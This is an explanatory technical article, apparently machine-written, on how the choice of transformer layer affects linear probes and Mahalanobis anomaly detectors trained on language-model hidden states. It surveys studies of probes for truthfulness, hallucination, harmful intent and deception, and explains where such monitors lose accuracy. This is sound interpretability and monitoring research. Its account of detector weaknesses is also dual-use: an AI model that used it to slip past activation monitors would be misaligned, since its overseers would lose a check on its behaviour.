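# How the choice of transformer layer affects activation-based classifiers and anomaly detectors in language models

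## Layers, hidden states and the detectors trained on them

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similarly built blocks called layers and make their prediction after the last layer. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for every token, called the token's activations at that layer. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used in much of this research, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector.

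Researchers train small classifiers on a model's hidden states, for instance to tell true statements from false ones or harmful requests from harmless ones. They also fit anomaly detectors, which learn from ordinary examples alone and flag inputs that differ from them. Both need little extra compute because the model already produces the hidden states. But both require choosing a layer, and a detector that does well on a middle layer may do badly on an early one or, less often, a late one. How much the choice matters depends on the model, the property being detected and the type of detector.

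### What each layer adds

Number the layers from 1 to L, and give the number 0 to the token embedding, the vector that the model looks up for a token before any layer has acted. Write $h_i^l$ for the vector at token position $i$ after layer $l$. This vector is the hidden state. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the rule that produces it in one line:

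$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

Each layer computes the new state by adding an attention output $a$ and then a feed-forward output $f$ to the old state. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes both steps. First, each attention head assigns a weight to position $i$ and to every earlier position, multiplies the old vectors at those positions by a learned matrix, and adds their weighted sum to the state at $i$. The feed-forward network then transforms the updated state at $i$ and adds the result to it. This can produce new features from what is already in that state, but only attention can bring in information from other positions.

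The word "bank" has the same embedding in "the river bank" and "the savings bank". From layer 1 onward, attention can add information from "river" or "savings", so the two hidden states at "bank" can differ. In "the bank of the river", the state at "bank" receives nothing from "river" at any layer, because tokens in these models can't attend to later ones. The state at "river" is the first that can hold information from both words. The choice of token and the choice of layer therefore both limit what a detector can find.

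The state after layer $l$ is the sum of the embedding and the updates from every layer up to and including $l$. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes it as the only channel through which the parts of the model communicate across layers and positions. The states after neighbouring layers differ by only one layer's update, so it is unsurprising that detector scores usually change gradually from one layer to the next.

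### Probes

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on labeled hidden states from a frozen language model. The simplest one uses the difference of class means. Suppose hidden states had two numbers instead of 4,096, and that two true statements gave (3, 1) and (5, 1) while two false ones gave (1, 1) and (1, 3). The class means are (4, 1) and (1, 2), and their difference is (3, −1). The score of a new state is its dot product with this difference, so (3, 2) scores 9 − 2 = 7. The midpoint between the two means scores 6, so the probe classifies the new state as true because its score is higher.

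Logistic regression has the same form but learns its direction $w$ and an offset $b$ by minimising its errors on the training set. It then turns the score $w \cdot h + b$ into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)})$. If training gives $w$ = (2, 0) and $b$ = −5, the state (3, 2) has a score of 1 and a probability of 0.73.

The difference of means ignores how widely the examples of one class scatter. If true statements differ enormously among themselves along the first coordinate, a gap of 3 there says little. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, correct for this with

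$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of means, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes (a table of how much the coordinates vary and vary together) and $I$ is the identity matrix. The number $\lambda$ sets the regularisation. A large $\lambda$ gives back the plain difference of means; a small one discounts the directions in which each class is widely spread. Some $\lambda$ is necessary in practice, because a covariance matrix over thousands of dimensions has no inverse when there are fewer examples than dimensions.

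### Anomaly detectors

An anomaly detector has no examples of the thing it should catch. It fits a description of normal data and scores new inputs by their distance from it. The standard distance is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a state lies from the normal mean in units of the normal data's own spread in each direction. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023), a paper on spotting text from outside a classifier's training distribution, uses its square, computed separately at each layer $l$:

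$$s(z_l) = (z_l - \mu_l)^\top \Sigma_l^{-1} (z_l - \mu_l)$$

Here $z_l$ is the new state, and $\mu_l$ and $\Sigma_l$ are the mean and covariance of the normal states at that layer. Say the normal states centre on (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 10 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, and no correlation. A new state at (10, 0) scores 100/100 = 1, which is unremarkable. A state at (0, 5) is only half as far away on a ruler, but it scores 25/1 = 25. With a threshold of, say, 9 the detector flags the second and passes the first. (Where the normal data come in several classes, the usual procedure computes one distance per class and keeps the smallest.)

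A probe is trained with labels to find a direction that separates the classes. The Mahalanobis distance uses every direction and gives the most weight to those in which normal text varies least, even if they are unrelated to the target anomaly, so there is no reason to expect both detectors to work best at the same layer.

### AUROC

Most studies of these detectors report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. For example, if two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.5 and 0.1, the positive scores higher in three of the four positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance performance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.

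AUROC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but it can therefore hide a badly placed one. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, reports a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B with an AUROC of 1.00 but an accuracy of 0.933. Accuracy was lower because the 0.5 cut-off was in the wrong place, even though the probe ranked the examples almost perfectly.

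Scores on this measure also depend heavily on the type of probe. Sadeghi and Becker compared two probes on the same hidden states, taken from a single layer a little under halfway up each of three models. The covariance-corrected probe scored 0.96 to 0.98, and the plain difference of means scored 0.60 to 0.89. A poor score at some layer may therefore be due to the probe rather than the layer.

### The layer sweep

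A layer sweep trains and scores the same type of detector separately at many or all layers. The practice comes from image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a linear classifier to the output of each layer of networks that sort photographs into categories. In ResNet-50, the probe's error fell at almost every block, from 0.99 on the raw pixels to 0.94 after the first block and 0.31 after the sixteenth and last. Training had pushed the network to make those same categories separable at the top. Language models are trained to predict the next token, so a probe's accuracy on the labels of interest need not keep rising through the last layer.

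Aiersilan's study is a typical recent sweep. The model is run once on each of 400 labelled items per dataset, where an item is a prompt followed by a truthful or hallucinated answer. Each run produces L + 1 hidden states at every token (the embedding plus one per layer), and Aiersilan keeps those at the answer's last token. One logistic probe is then trained per layer, with 70% of the items for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. Aiersilan repeats this with three random seeds and plots mean test AUROC against layer. Running the model takes the most compute, but each item needs only one run however many layers the sweep covers.

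The test set is only 80 items (20% of 400), so small differences between layers in such a plot are weak evidence that one layer is better than another. On the easiest dataset, made of simple true and false statements, several late layers scored 1.000, and Aiersilan notes that the location of the "best" layer was therefore arbitrary.

Researchers often compare models of different sizes by relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the number of layers. On the three natural-language benchmarks, Aiersilan's best layers were 13 to 18 of 32 for Llama and Mistral (relative depth 0.41 to 0.56) and 19 to 25 of 28 for Qwen2.5 (0.68 to 0.89). Qwen2.5's best layers were therefore still deeper than those of the other two models after rescaling.

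The layer that scores best on the test data is called the oracle layer, because a user could not identify it without seeing that data. The 2023 paper on out-of-distribution text found that the last layer, then the usual choice, was rarely the oracle layer. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that the oracle layer was in the middle of the stack in each case, but that its exact position varied substantially with the dataset and the model. The oracle layer's score is an upper limit, so quoting it as the detector's expected performance overstates what a user would get.

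### What has to stay fixed

A sweep across layers isolates the effect of depth only if nothing else changes between layers. Comparing sweeps from different papers isolates it less well, because the papers differ in several choices at once.

Token position probably matters most of these. The usual default is the last token, since attention can bring information from all earlier tokens into its hidden state. The alternatives are to average the states across tokens, or to score every token and keep the maximum. Sadeghi and Becker compared all three. Maximum pooling scored 0.04 to 0.10 AUROC lower than the last token, but they had fitted the probe's direction at the last token only. The loss therefore shows that this direction does not carry over to other positions, not that pooling cannot work. Averaging lowered AUROC by up to 0.016 on truthfulness and made no significant difference on sentiment,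 which reviews express throughout. In a blog post on probes that learn how to weight the tokens, the research group EleutherAI found that averaging did better than the last token on one collection of datasets and worse on another.

The last token can also be a poor place to read the hidden state when the model generated the text itself. Wang and colleagues noticed that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct tends to keep writing after it has answered, until it reaches the length limit. Asked in which corner of Missouri a radio station lies, it named the Ozark Mountains and then repeated the sentence until it was cut off, so the last token belonged to a repetition. Taking the state at the end of the first sentence improved every detection method they tried on Llama. It helped much less with Mistral-7B-Instruct, which usually stops when it has answered.

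The appropriate strength of regularisation depends on the scale of the activations. Sadeghi and Becker measured the average variance per dimension within a class at about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma, Google's open model family. A $\lambda$ of 1 would dominate the covariance in Llama and be negligible in Gemma, so they set $\lambda$ as a multiple of that average. The scale can also shift between layers of one model, because every layer adds to the running sum. Early transformers normalised the output of each block, but modern ones normalise the input and leave the running sum itself unnormalised, as Ferrando and colleagues explain. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) accounts for changes in scale by choosing the penalty separately at each layer, using cross-validation inside the training set. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, used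 a fixed ridge penalty of 0.01 for their linear probes across 25 models. A fixed penalty is simpler to report, but changes in scale could then account for part of any slope in the curve across layers.

Papers also number layers differently. Wang and colleagues count from 1. Sadeghi and Becker count from 0 and leave out the embedding, so their layer 14 is the fifteenth block. In one table of results, Aiersilan uses 0 for the embedding when counting hidden states and for the first block when counting attention patterns. An off-by-one error hardly matters in the middle of a deep model, but at the bottom it means confusing a state that contains no context with one that contains some.

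### What the curves look like

Sadeghi and Becker swept ten depths, from one eighth to seven eighths of the way up, in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. One label was whether an answer to a question from the benchmark TruthfulQA is true. Another, called "unknown", was whether the model failed to produce a correct answer to a trivia question in six attempts. These are the AUROCs for two of the models at eight of the depths, with relative depth as they count it:

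| Relative depth | Truthfulness, Llama | Truthfulness, Gemma | "Unknown", Llama | "Unknown", Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.886 | 0.821 | 0.782 | 0.650 |
| 0.25 | 0.931 | 0.894 | 0.888 | 0.885 |
| 0.375 | 0.958 | 0.947 | 0.911 | 0.929 |
| 0.4375 | 0.960 | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.933 |
| 0.5 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 0.918 | 0.937 |
| 0.625 | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.919 | 0.928 |
| 0.75 | 0.939 | 0.953 | 0.917 | 0.925 |
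| 0.875 | 0.937 | 0.949 | 0.921 | 0.915 |

All four columns rise steeply and then level off. After that, truthfulness falls a little in both models, while "unknown" stays flat in Llama and falls slightly in Gemma. From three eighths of the depth upward, no curve in the full sweep moves by more than 0.04. Even changes this small can matter, since Llama's drop on truthfulness from 0.960 to 0.937 increases the share of wrongly ordered pairs by more than half, from 4.0% to 6.3%. The sweep stops short of the last few layers, so it could miss a sharper fall there.

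A probe's score can fall by the final layer. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) probed for whether a question is unanswerable, and the score in Qwen-7B fell from 0.963 at layers 17–19 to 0.845 at the final layer. In the same sweep, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B ended close to their peak scores.

At the other extreme, *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* found AUROCs above 0.996 from 30% of the depth to the top layer in four sizes of Gemma 3. The best layer was 8 of 26 in the smallest model and 33 of 34 in the next, but AUROC varied so little across this range that the difference means nothing. Probes on all four models passed 0.98 within the first fifth of the layers. The paper warns that probes that succeed so early may be responding to differences in the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the conversation) rather than to deception, so it excludes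 the first 30% of layers from selection.

The label a probe predicts can change how its accuracy varies with depth. In Li and Subramani's sweep, linear probes for a word's dictionary form lost accuracy in deeper layers, from about 0.9 to 0.3 in the worst case, while in English, probes for its grammatical ending stayed between 0.9 and 1.0 at every layer. The choice of detector can also affect the curve. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports nearly flat curves in three model families and a dip in a fourth, Qwen2.5, where two detectors that project the state onto a single direction fell below 0.80 across layers 2 to 20. A third detector, fitted to the same models with the same labels, stayed above 0.95 across those layers.

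## Theoretical reasons why detection changes with depth

Each layer of a transformer computes its hidden states only from those of the layer before, so a deep layer can't contain any information about the input that wasn't already in the token embeddings. Probes still tend to do worse on early layers than on middle ones. Depth changes where information about the input is and how easily a simple detector can read it.

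### Information cannot grow, but a probe can improve

The limit on the total is a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Mutual information, $I(X;Y)$, is the amount by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ for an observer with unlimited computing power. For any function $t$,

$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

Let $Y$ be the label and $H^l$ the list of hidden states at all token positions after layer $l$. Since $H^{l+1}$ is a function of $H^l$, it follows that $I(H^L;Y) \le \dots \le I(H^1;Y) \le I(H^0;Y)$. A classifier with unlimited data and computing power would do at least as well on the embeddings as on any later layer. (It could simply run the language model itself.)

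An ordinary probe is far from this ideal, partly because it usually reads a single position, while the inequality only covers all positions together. If a set of true and false statements all end in a full stop, the last token has the same state in every statement at layer 0. A probe on that token scores exactly 0.5 until attention brings in information from the earlier words. Averaging over positions doesn't remove the problem, because "they say dogs chase cats" and "they say cats chase dogs" have the same average embedding.

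Some properties need several such steps. In "the bank of the river had flooded", the state at "flooded" can receive information from "bank" and "river" only separately at layer 1. The state at "river" can combine the two words at layer 1, so the state at "flooded" can receive the combination at layer 2 or later.

The other restriction is that most probes are linear. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the difficulty with an intercepted message in cipher. Its mutual information with the sender's plans is high, but a reader who can't break the cipher learns nothing from it. They therefore define information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the observer is able to use:

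$$L_\mathcal{V}(X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f(Y \mid X)\right], \qquad I_\mathcal{V} = L_\mathcal{V}(\text{no input}) - L_\mathcal{V}(X)$$

The first quantity is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in the family can reach when given $X$. The usable information $I_\mathcal{V}$ is the improvement over the best prediction without $X$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, $I_\mathcal{V}$ is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only logistic regressions, $I_\mathcal{V}$ is the reduction in log loss that the best linear probe achieves. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation, as it does when someone deciphers the message.

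For example, suppose a state holds two numbers, $a$ and $b$, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is whether they are equal. Together they determine the label, so the mutual information between the state and the label is one bit. But no linear probe on $a$ and $b$ achieves a lower expected log loss than guessing, so the linearly usable information is zero. If a feed-forward network then adds the product $ab$ as a third coordinate, a linear probe can predict the label from that coordinate, and the usable information rises to one bit.

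An early layer can contain the relevant information even if a probe scores poorly there. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the more general point that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high mutual information with a label but low usable information. A more flexible probe might recover more from early layers, but it would need more data. Xu and colleagues prove that the error in estimating usable information from $N$ examples typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$, and that their bound on this error is looser for richer families of predictors.

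### Why the score can fall near the top

The model predicts the next token by normalising the last hidden state and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The last layer's state at position $i$ is used only to predict token $i+1$, because no further attention step can read it. Attention at every later position can still read a middle layer's state at position $i$, so information about the text in that state may help to predict much later tokens. Training therefore favours keeping such information in the middle layers more than in the last.

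It gives no particular reason to erase the information either. Each layer adds to a running sum, so earlier content remains readable unless later updates cancel or outweigh it. Detection may therefore decline in late layers, but this argument can't be used to predict by how much. This is consistent with the earlier sweeps for unanswerable questions, where detection fell sharply in only one of three models.

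The best evidence that states move towards the next-token prediction comes from decoding intermediate layers as if they were the last one. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this method, the logit lens, in 2020. The real output depends on $h^l$ plus the updates from all later layers. The logit lens sets those updates to zero:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h^l) = \text{Norm}(h^l)\,W_U$$

In GPT-2, the predictions decoded from successive layers converged fairly steadily on the final answer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the usual pattern as a change from diffuse predictions in early layers to sharp final ones. *LogitLens4LLMs* (2025) extends the logit lens to Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1.

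However, the logit lens is unreliable on some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens was also systematically biased towards certain tokens. Its average prediction differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, whereas the average outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits.

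Their alternative, the tuned lens, learns a matrix $A_l$ and an offset $b_l$ for each layer and decodes $A_l h^l + b_l$ instead of $h^l$. They train both to match the model's final output, which allows for layers that represent the same feature along different directions. The tuned lens had much lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the actual next token) than the logit lens, and its perplexity fell from layer to layer. In Xu and colleagues' terms, usable information about the next token grows with depth. This supports half of the argument above, but only probes for truthfulness or harmful intent can test whether information about those properties becomes less usable at the same time.

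Belrose and colleagues also found that the translation learned at one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest loss. The loss was larger when the two layers' covariances differed more, and the covariance often changed sharply at the final layer. This is another reason to expect detection scores to be similar at neighbouring middle layers but different at the final layer.

### Whether distribution shift explains the decline

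Research on images suggests a different cause for the decline in the last layers, the shift between pretraining data and new data. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) probed every layer of an 86-million-parameter vision transformer, a model that processes an image as a sequence of patches. It had been pretrained to classify pictures from ImageNet-21k. On new datasets, the last layers did worse than the middle ones, and the gap widened as the new images became less like the training images. After the model was fine-tuned on each dataset, accuracy rose through to the last layer. Odonnat and colleagues were responding to a 2025 paper by Skean and colleagues, which had attributed the decline to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each element from the ones before it.

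The fine-tuning comparison doesn't separate the effect of shift from that of the training objective, though. Fine-tuning exposes the model to the new images but also trains its top layers to predict the same labels as the probe. One would expect this training alone to produce a rising curve, as in Alain and Bengio's image classifiers. The comparison also lacks a direct measure of shift and orders the datasets by how well the fine-tuned model did on them.

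Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) provide more convincing evidence in a larger follow-up, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, which tested 15 vision models. In one experiment, they fitted the probe on clean photographs and evaluated it on corrupted ones. As the corruption became more severe, the best depth for the probe moved towards earlier layers. They call their findings observational because the models also differ in architecture, training objective and data.

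The same paper covers nine language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on 24 text-classification tasks. Middle layers again did better than the last layer. The best layer was around 70% of the way through Qwen3 and near 50% in Llama 3 and Gemma 3. But the paper's conclusions link the size of the gain to shift only for the vision models.

One of the vision results appears to reverse in language models. The vision families trained on the most data gained least from choosing a better layer and component. Among the language models, Qwen3 was trained on the most data (36 trillion tokens), and its two larger versions gained more than any other model (3.6 and 4.1 percentage points, against 2.0 to 3.0 for Llama 3 and Gemma 3). The comparison covers only three families, and their training methods differ, so it can't settle the question, but it doesn't support applying the vision explanation to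 language models. The better-supported reason for a late decline in language models is that the top layer is used only to predict the next token, although these experiments don't test that directly either.

### The size of the linear signal

How well a linear probe can do at a given layer depends on the difference between the class means, $\delta$, and on the covariance within the classes, $\Sigma$. Suppose both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance. The best direction is then $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. Along it, the gap between the mean scores is $\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta$, and the variance of the scores within each class is the same number. The gap measured in standard deviations is therefore its square root, $s$:

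$$s^2 = \delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta, \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because AUROC compares two random scores, each with its own noise. The whitened shift $s$ is the distance between the class means after a rescaling that gives every direction a variance of 1 and removes all correlation.

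A layer can increase $s$ by moving the class means apart or by reducing the spread along the line between them. It can also increase $s$ through a coordinate whose mean and spread are the same in both classes, if that coordinate is correlated with one whose mean differs. Suppose the first coordinate's mean differs by 1 between the classes and its standard deviation is 1, which alone gives an AUROC of 0.76. The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of 0.9 with the first within each class. Subtracting 0.9 times the second from the first keeps the difference in means at 1 but reduces the standard deviation to 0.44, which raises the AUROC to 0.95.

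Something similar seems to happen in real hidden states. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, compared linear detectors of hallucination on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with three datasets each. These are their AUROCs at the best layer, averaged over the nine combinations:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Projection onto the difference of means | 0.834 |
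| The same plus four further directions | 0.891 |
| Linear discriminant with a regularised covariance | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with a strong penalty | 0.952 |
| Logistic regression after removing the difference of means | 0.499 |

A single direction out of roughly 4,000 gives an AUROC of 0.834. Taking the covariance into account closes 73% of the gap between that and the best result. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal's apparent complexity comes from the difficulty of estimating a large covariance matrix. Replacing the logistic regression with a small neural network changed the AUROC by at most 0.002. They ran that comparison only at the best layer, so it is still unknown whether a nonlinear probe would help at early layers, where in theory it has more room to improve detection.

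The 0.499 is expected once the class means are equal, because $\delta$ is then zero and so is $s$. Logistic regression also minimizes its loss with all weights at zero in this case, whatever the shape of the two classes. The result therefore doesn't rule out differences in spread or other nonlinear structure.

Lee and colleagues also restrict their claims to paired examples, in which the model reads prepared factual and hallucinated responses instead of writing its own. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the best-layer detector had an AUROC of 0.943 on paired examples from TruthfulQA. When they applied the difference of means from those examples to answers the model had generated, the AUROC was 0.477. The difference of means computed from the generated answers was nearly orthogonal to the one from paired examples (cosine −0.095). Free generation may still produce a strong mean shift at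 some layer, but in this test the direction of the shift did not carry over from paired examples.

In the paired setting, the signal extended over several neighbouring layers. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-7B scored above 0.93 at every layer from 17 to 21. This spread is why averaging probes across layers, as Lee and colleagues do with LayerMix, can work.

### Artefacts of scale

Multiplying all of a layer's hidden states by a constant doesn't change the whitened shift, because $\delta$ and the standard deviations scale by the same factor. But a fixed penalty on the classifier's squared weights has less effect on a layer with larger activations. If the hidden states become $c$ times as long, weights $c$ times smaller give the same predictions, and their penalty is $c^2$ times smaller.

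If the updates in the residual stream were uncorrelated and equally long, the length of their sum would grow with the square root of the number of layers. It would double between layers 4 and 16, which would cut the effective penalty to a quarter. On data that need strong regularisation, this alone could produce a late decline. Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by standardising each coordinate before fitting the probe, but the penalty still affects their results. Making it 1,000 times stronger raised the AUROC of a last-layer probe on instruction-tuned models from 0.889 to 0.921, and that of logistic regression at the oracle layer from 0.935 to 0.957. The gap between them narrowed from 0.046 to 0.036 without any change in the language models.

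Scale may also explain an odd result in the follow-up by Odonnat and colleagues. On text, the residual stream at 60% depth improved on the final layer by only 0.5 percentage points on average, while the input to the feed-forward network at the same depth improved on it by 2.4 points. That input is a normalised copy of the residual stream partway through the layer, so it can't contain more information than the residual stream at that point. The text probes used the same penalty at every layer and component, and their vectors were averaged over tokens. Normalising first could have helped by preventing a few very long vectors from dominating that average and by making the scale more uniform across layers.

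A few very large dimensions cause a separate problem. In Pythia-12B, Belrose and colleagues found that layer 4 introduced two outlier dimensions that dominated the covariance from that layer on. When they removed those two, the covariance changed smoothly with depth. A detector that ignores covariance can fail abruptly at such a layer. Suppose one coordinate has a true shift of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, while an outlier coordinate has no shift and a standard deviation of 100. With 100 examples per class, the sample means of the outlier coordinate will typically differ by about 14 by chance. The difference of means is then roughly (2, 14), and a probe that projects onto it scores about 0.50 because the outlier coordinate accounts for nearly all the variance in the projection. Standardising both coordinates raises the score to about 0.92.

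Full whitening removes correlations between features as well as standardising them, and it can make detection worse when data is limited. When Lee and colleagues whitened the hidden states before fitting the same penalised logistic regression, the AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.790. Whitening amplifies directions with little variance, many of which contain only noise. The Mahalanobis distance includes the same whitening step, but has no labels that could be used to down-weight the noise afterwards.

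### Why anomaly detectors can depend more on the layer

The Mahalanobis distance has a disadvantage compared with a probe, even when the covariance is known perfectly. If normal and anomalous states are both Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, with the same covariance and means that are 5 apart after whitening, an ideal linear probe has an AUROC of $\Phi(5/\sqrt{2})$ = 0.9998.

The Mahalanobis detector uses the squared distance from the normal mean, which for a normal example is a sum of 4,096 squared standard normal variables. This sum has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of about 90. The anomaly adds $5^2$ = 25 to the mean, which is small compared with the ordinary variation. With $d$ dimensions, both distances are close to normally distributed when $d$ is large, so

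$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{s^2}{2\sqrt{d+s^2}}\right)$$

For $s$ = 5 this gives 0.58. The detector is barely better than chance on data that a probe separates almost perfectly, because the probe uses one direction and the distance adds up noise from all 4,096. The same formulas give these values for other shifts:

| Whitened shift | Ideal linear probe | Mahalanobis detector |
|---|---|---|
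| 1 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 0.58 |
| 10 | >0.9999 | 0.78 |
| 15 | >0.9999 | 0.96 |
| 20 | >0.9999 | 0.999 |

An anomaly detector's performance can depend far more on the layer than a probe's. If the whitened shift were 5 at one layer and 20 at another, the probe would perform about equally well at both, while the anomaly detector would go from near chance to near perfect. The reverse can hold when the shifts are smaller. Between shifts of 1 and 2, the probe improves a good deal and the anomaly detector hardly at all.

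The number of dimensions also affects detection. If the shift of 5 lay entirely within 50 known directions and the detector used only those, it would score about 0.93. But without labels, a user has no direct way to know which directions to keep, and the intrinsic dimension of the states can change with depth.

These results depend heavily on the assumption of equal covariance. Suppose instead that the anomalies have the same mean as normal text but 10% more variance in every direction. A linear probe scores 0.5, since there is no shift, but the Mahalanobis detector scores 0.999, because small differences add up across 4,096 dimensions. With 10% less variance, the Mahalanobis detector scores about 0.0004, ranking nearly every anomaly as more normal than the normal examples. Real differences in spread won't be so uniform, but modest ones that vary from layer to layer could greatly raise or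 lower an anomaly detector's score. Harmless changes of topic or format could have the same effect and cause false alarms.

Lee and colleagues' results give a rough idea of where real signals fall in the table. In this model, an AUROC of 0.952 corresponds to a whitened shift of about 2.4, at which the Mahalanobis detector would score 0.52. Their last-layer probe's AUROC of 0.918 corresponds to a shift of 2.0 and a Mahalanobis score of 0.51. The true shifts may be larger, because a probe trained on limited data falls short of the ideal one. But if they are close to these values, a full-dimensional anomaly detector would miss this kind of hallucination at every layer unless the hallucinated examples also differed in spread.

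## Probing layers for grammar, meaning and context

Grammar is a good test of these expectations because linguists know how much context each label requires. "Paris" is a noun almost wherever it occurs. "Walk" may be a noun or a verb, depending on its neighbours, and working out whom "she" refers to can take several sentences. If layers combine words step by step, probes for these labels should score best at different depths.

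### The order of tasks in BERT

The best-known evidence comes from *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney and colleagues, 2019). BERT is a transformer that Google released in 2018, with 12 layers in its base version. It learns by filling in hidden words. Unlike in Llama, each token can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

Tenney and colleagues kept BERT frozen and trained probes for tasks that older language software performed in sequence: tagging parts of speech, parsing, recognising names, assigning semantic roles (who did what to whom) and resolving coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Each probe takes as input BERT's states for one word or phrase, or for a pair of them. A coreference probe, for example, might take the states for "Disney" and "it" and predict whether they corefer.

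They summarised the depth of each task in two ways. For the centre of gravity, one probe reads a weighted mixture of all the layers. The weights $s^l$ are positive, add up to 1 and are learned along with the probe. Their average position is

$$\text{centre of gravity} = \sum_{l=0}^{L} l\, s^l$$

The expected layer needs a series of probes, each of which may use only the layers up to $l$. Write $\Delta^l$ for the improvement in score when layer $l$ becomes available. Then

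$$\text{expected layer} = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l\,\Delta^l}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} \Delta^l}$$

Here is an invented example for a model with four layers:

| Layer | Mixing weight | Score using layers up to this one | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.60 | – |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The centre of gravity is 0.1 + 0.4 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.5. The improvements add up to 0.30, so the expected layer is (0.20 + 0.16 + 0.06)/0.30 = 1.4. Two thirds of the improvement comes with layer 1, while the full probe puts its largest weight on layer 3. A layer with longer vectors also counts for more at the same weight, unless the probe normalises the vectors first. Neither the centre of gravity nor the expected layer is the best layer in an ordinary sweep, so neither can be used directly to choose a layer for a detector.

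In BERT, the information for each task became readable in the same order as the steps in the older software. Parts of speech came in the lowest layers, followed by parsing, names, semantic roles and finally coreference, according to a conference poster by Tenney and colleagues. Individual sentences could depart from this order, with a semantic role becoming readable before the correct label for a name. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place. They changed the label to an organisation, the team, only after identifying "toronto" as the thing being "smoked".

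### How firm the order is

An average over a whole dataset also depends on which examples are in it. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021) examined the effect of context length, the amount of text needed for a prediction. Suppose task A has an expected layer of 2 on examples with short contexts and 6 on those with long ones, while task B has 3 and 7. Task A comes earlier at both lengths. But if 80% of A's examples are long and only 20% of B's are, and the total improvement across layers is the same for both tasks at both lengths, the pooled values are 5.2 for A and 3.8 for B, so A appears to come later. With seven real tasks, changing the mix of lengths could produce 196 different rankings.

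The ranking also depends on the method. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reproduced the BERT order on GPT-2 with a conventional probe, a small neural network. It then located the attention heads essential to each task and computed their centre of gravity across the layers. By this measure, semantic roles, constituents (the phrases of a sentence) and coreference all lay lower than parts of speech. The heads essential to a task may sit well below the layer where the answer is easiest to extract with a probe, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but they make it hard to assign a task to a single layer.

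*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same order in a Dutch BERT and in multilingual BERT, using probes on single layers as well as on mixtures of layers. But even within part-of-speech tagging, the useful information was spread over different parts of the network.

A 2022 re-examination of the BERT results raised a more fundamental objection, concluding that the evidence for a pipeline was inconclusive. Its probe, GridLoc, accounts for token position, training round and random seed as well as layer, and it detected stronger regularities than those between layers. Coreference has tended to need more depth than parts of speech in most probing sweeps, but the finer ranking is not well established.

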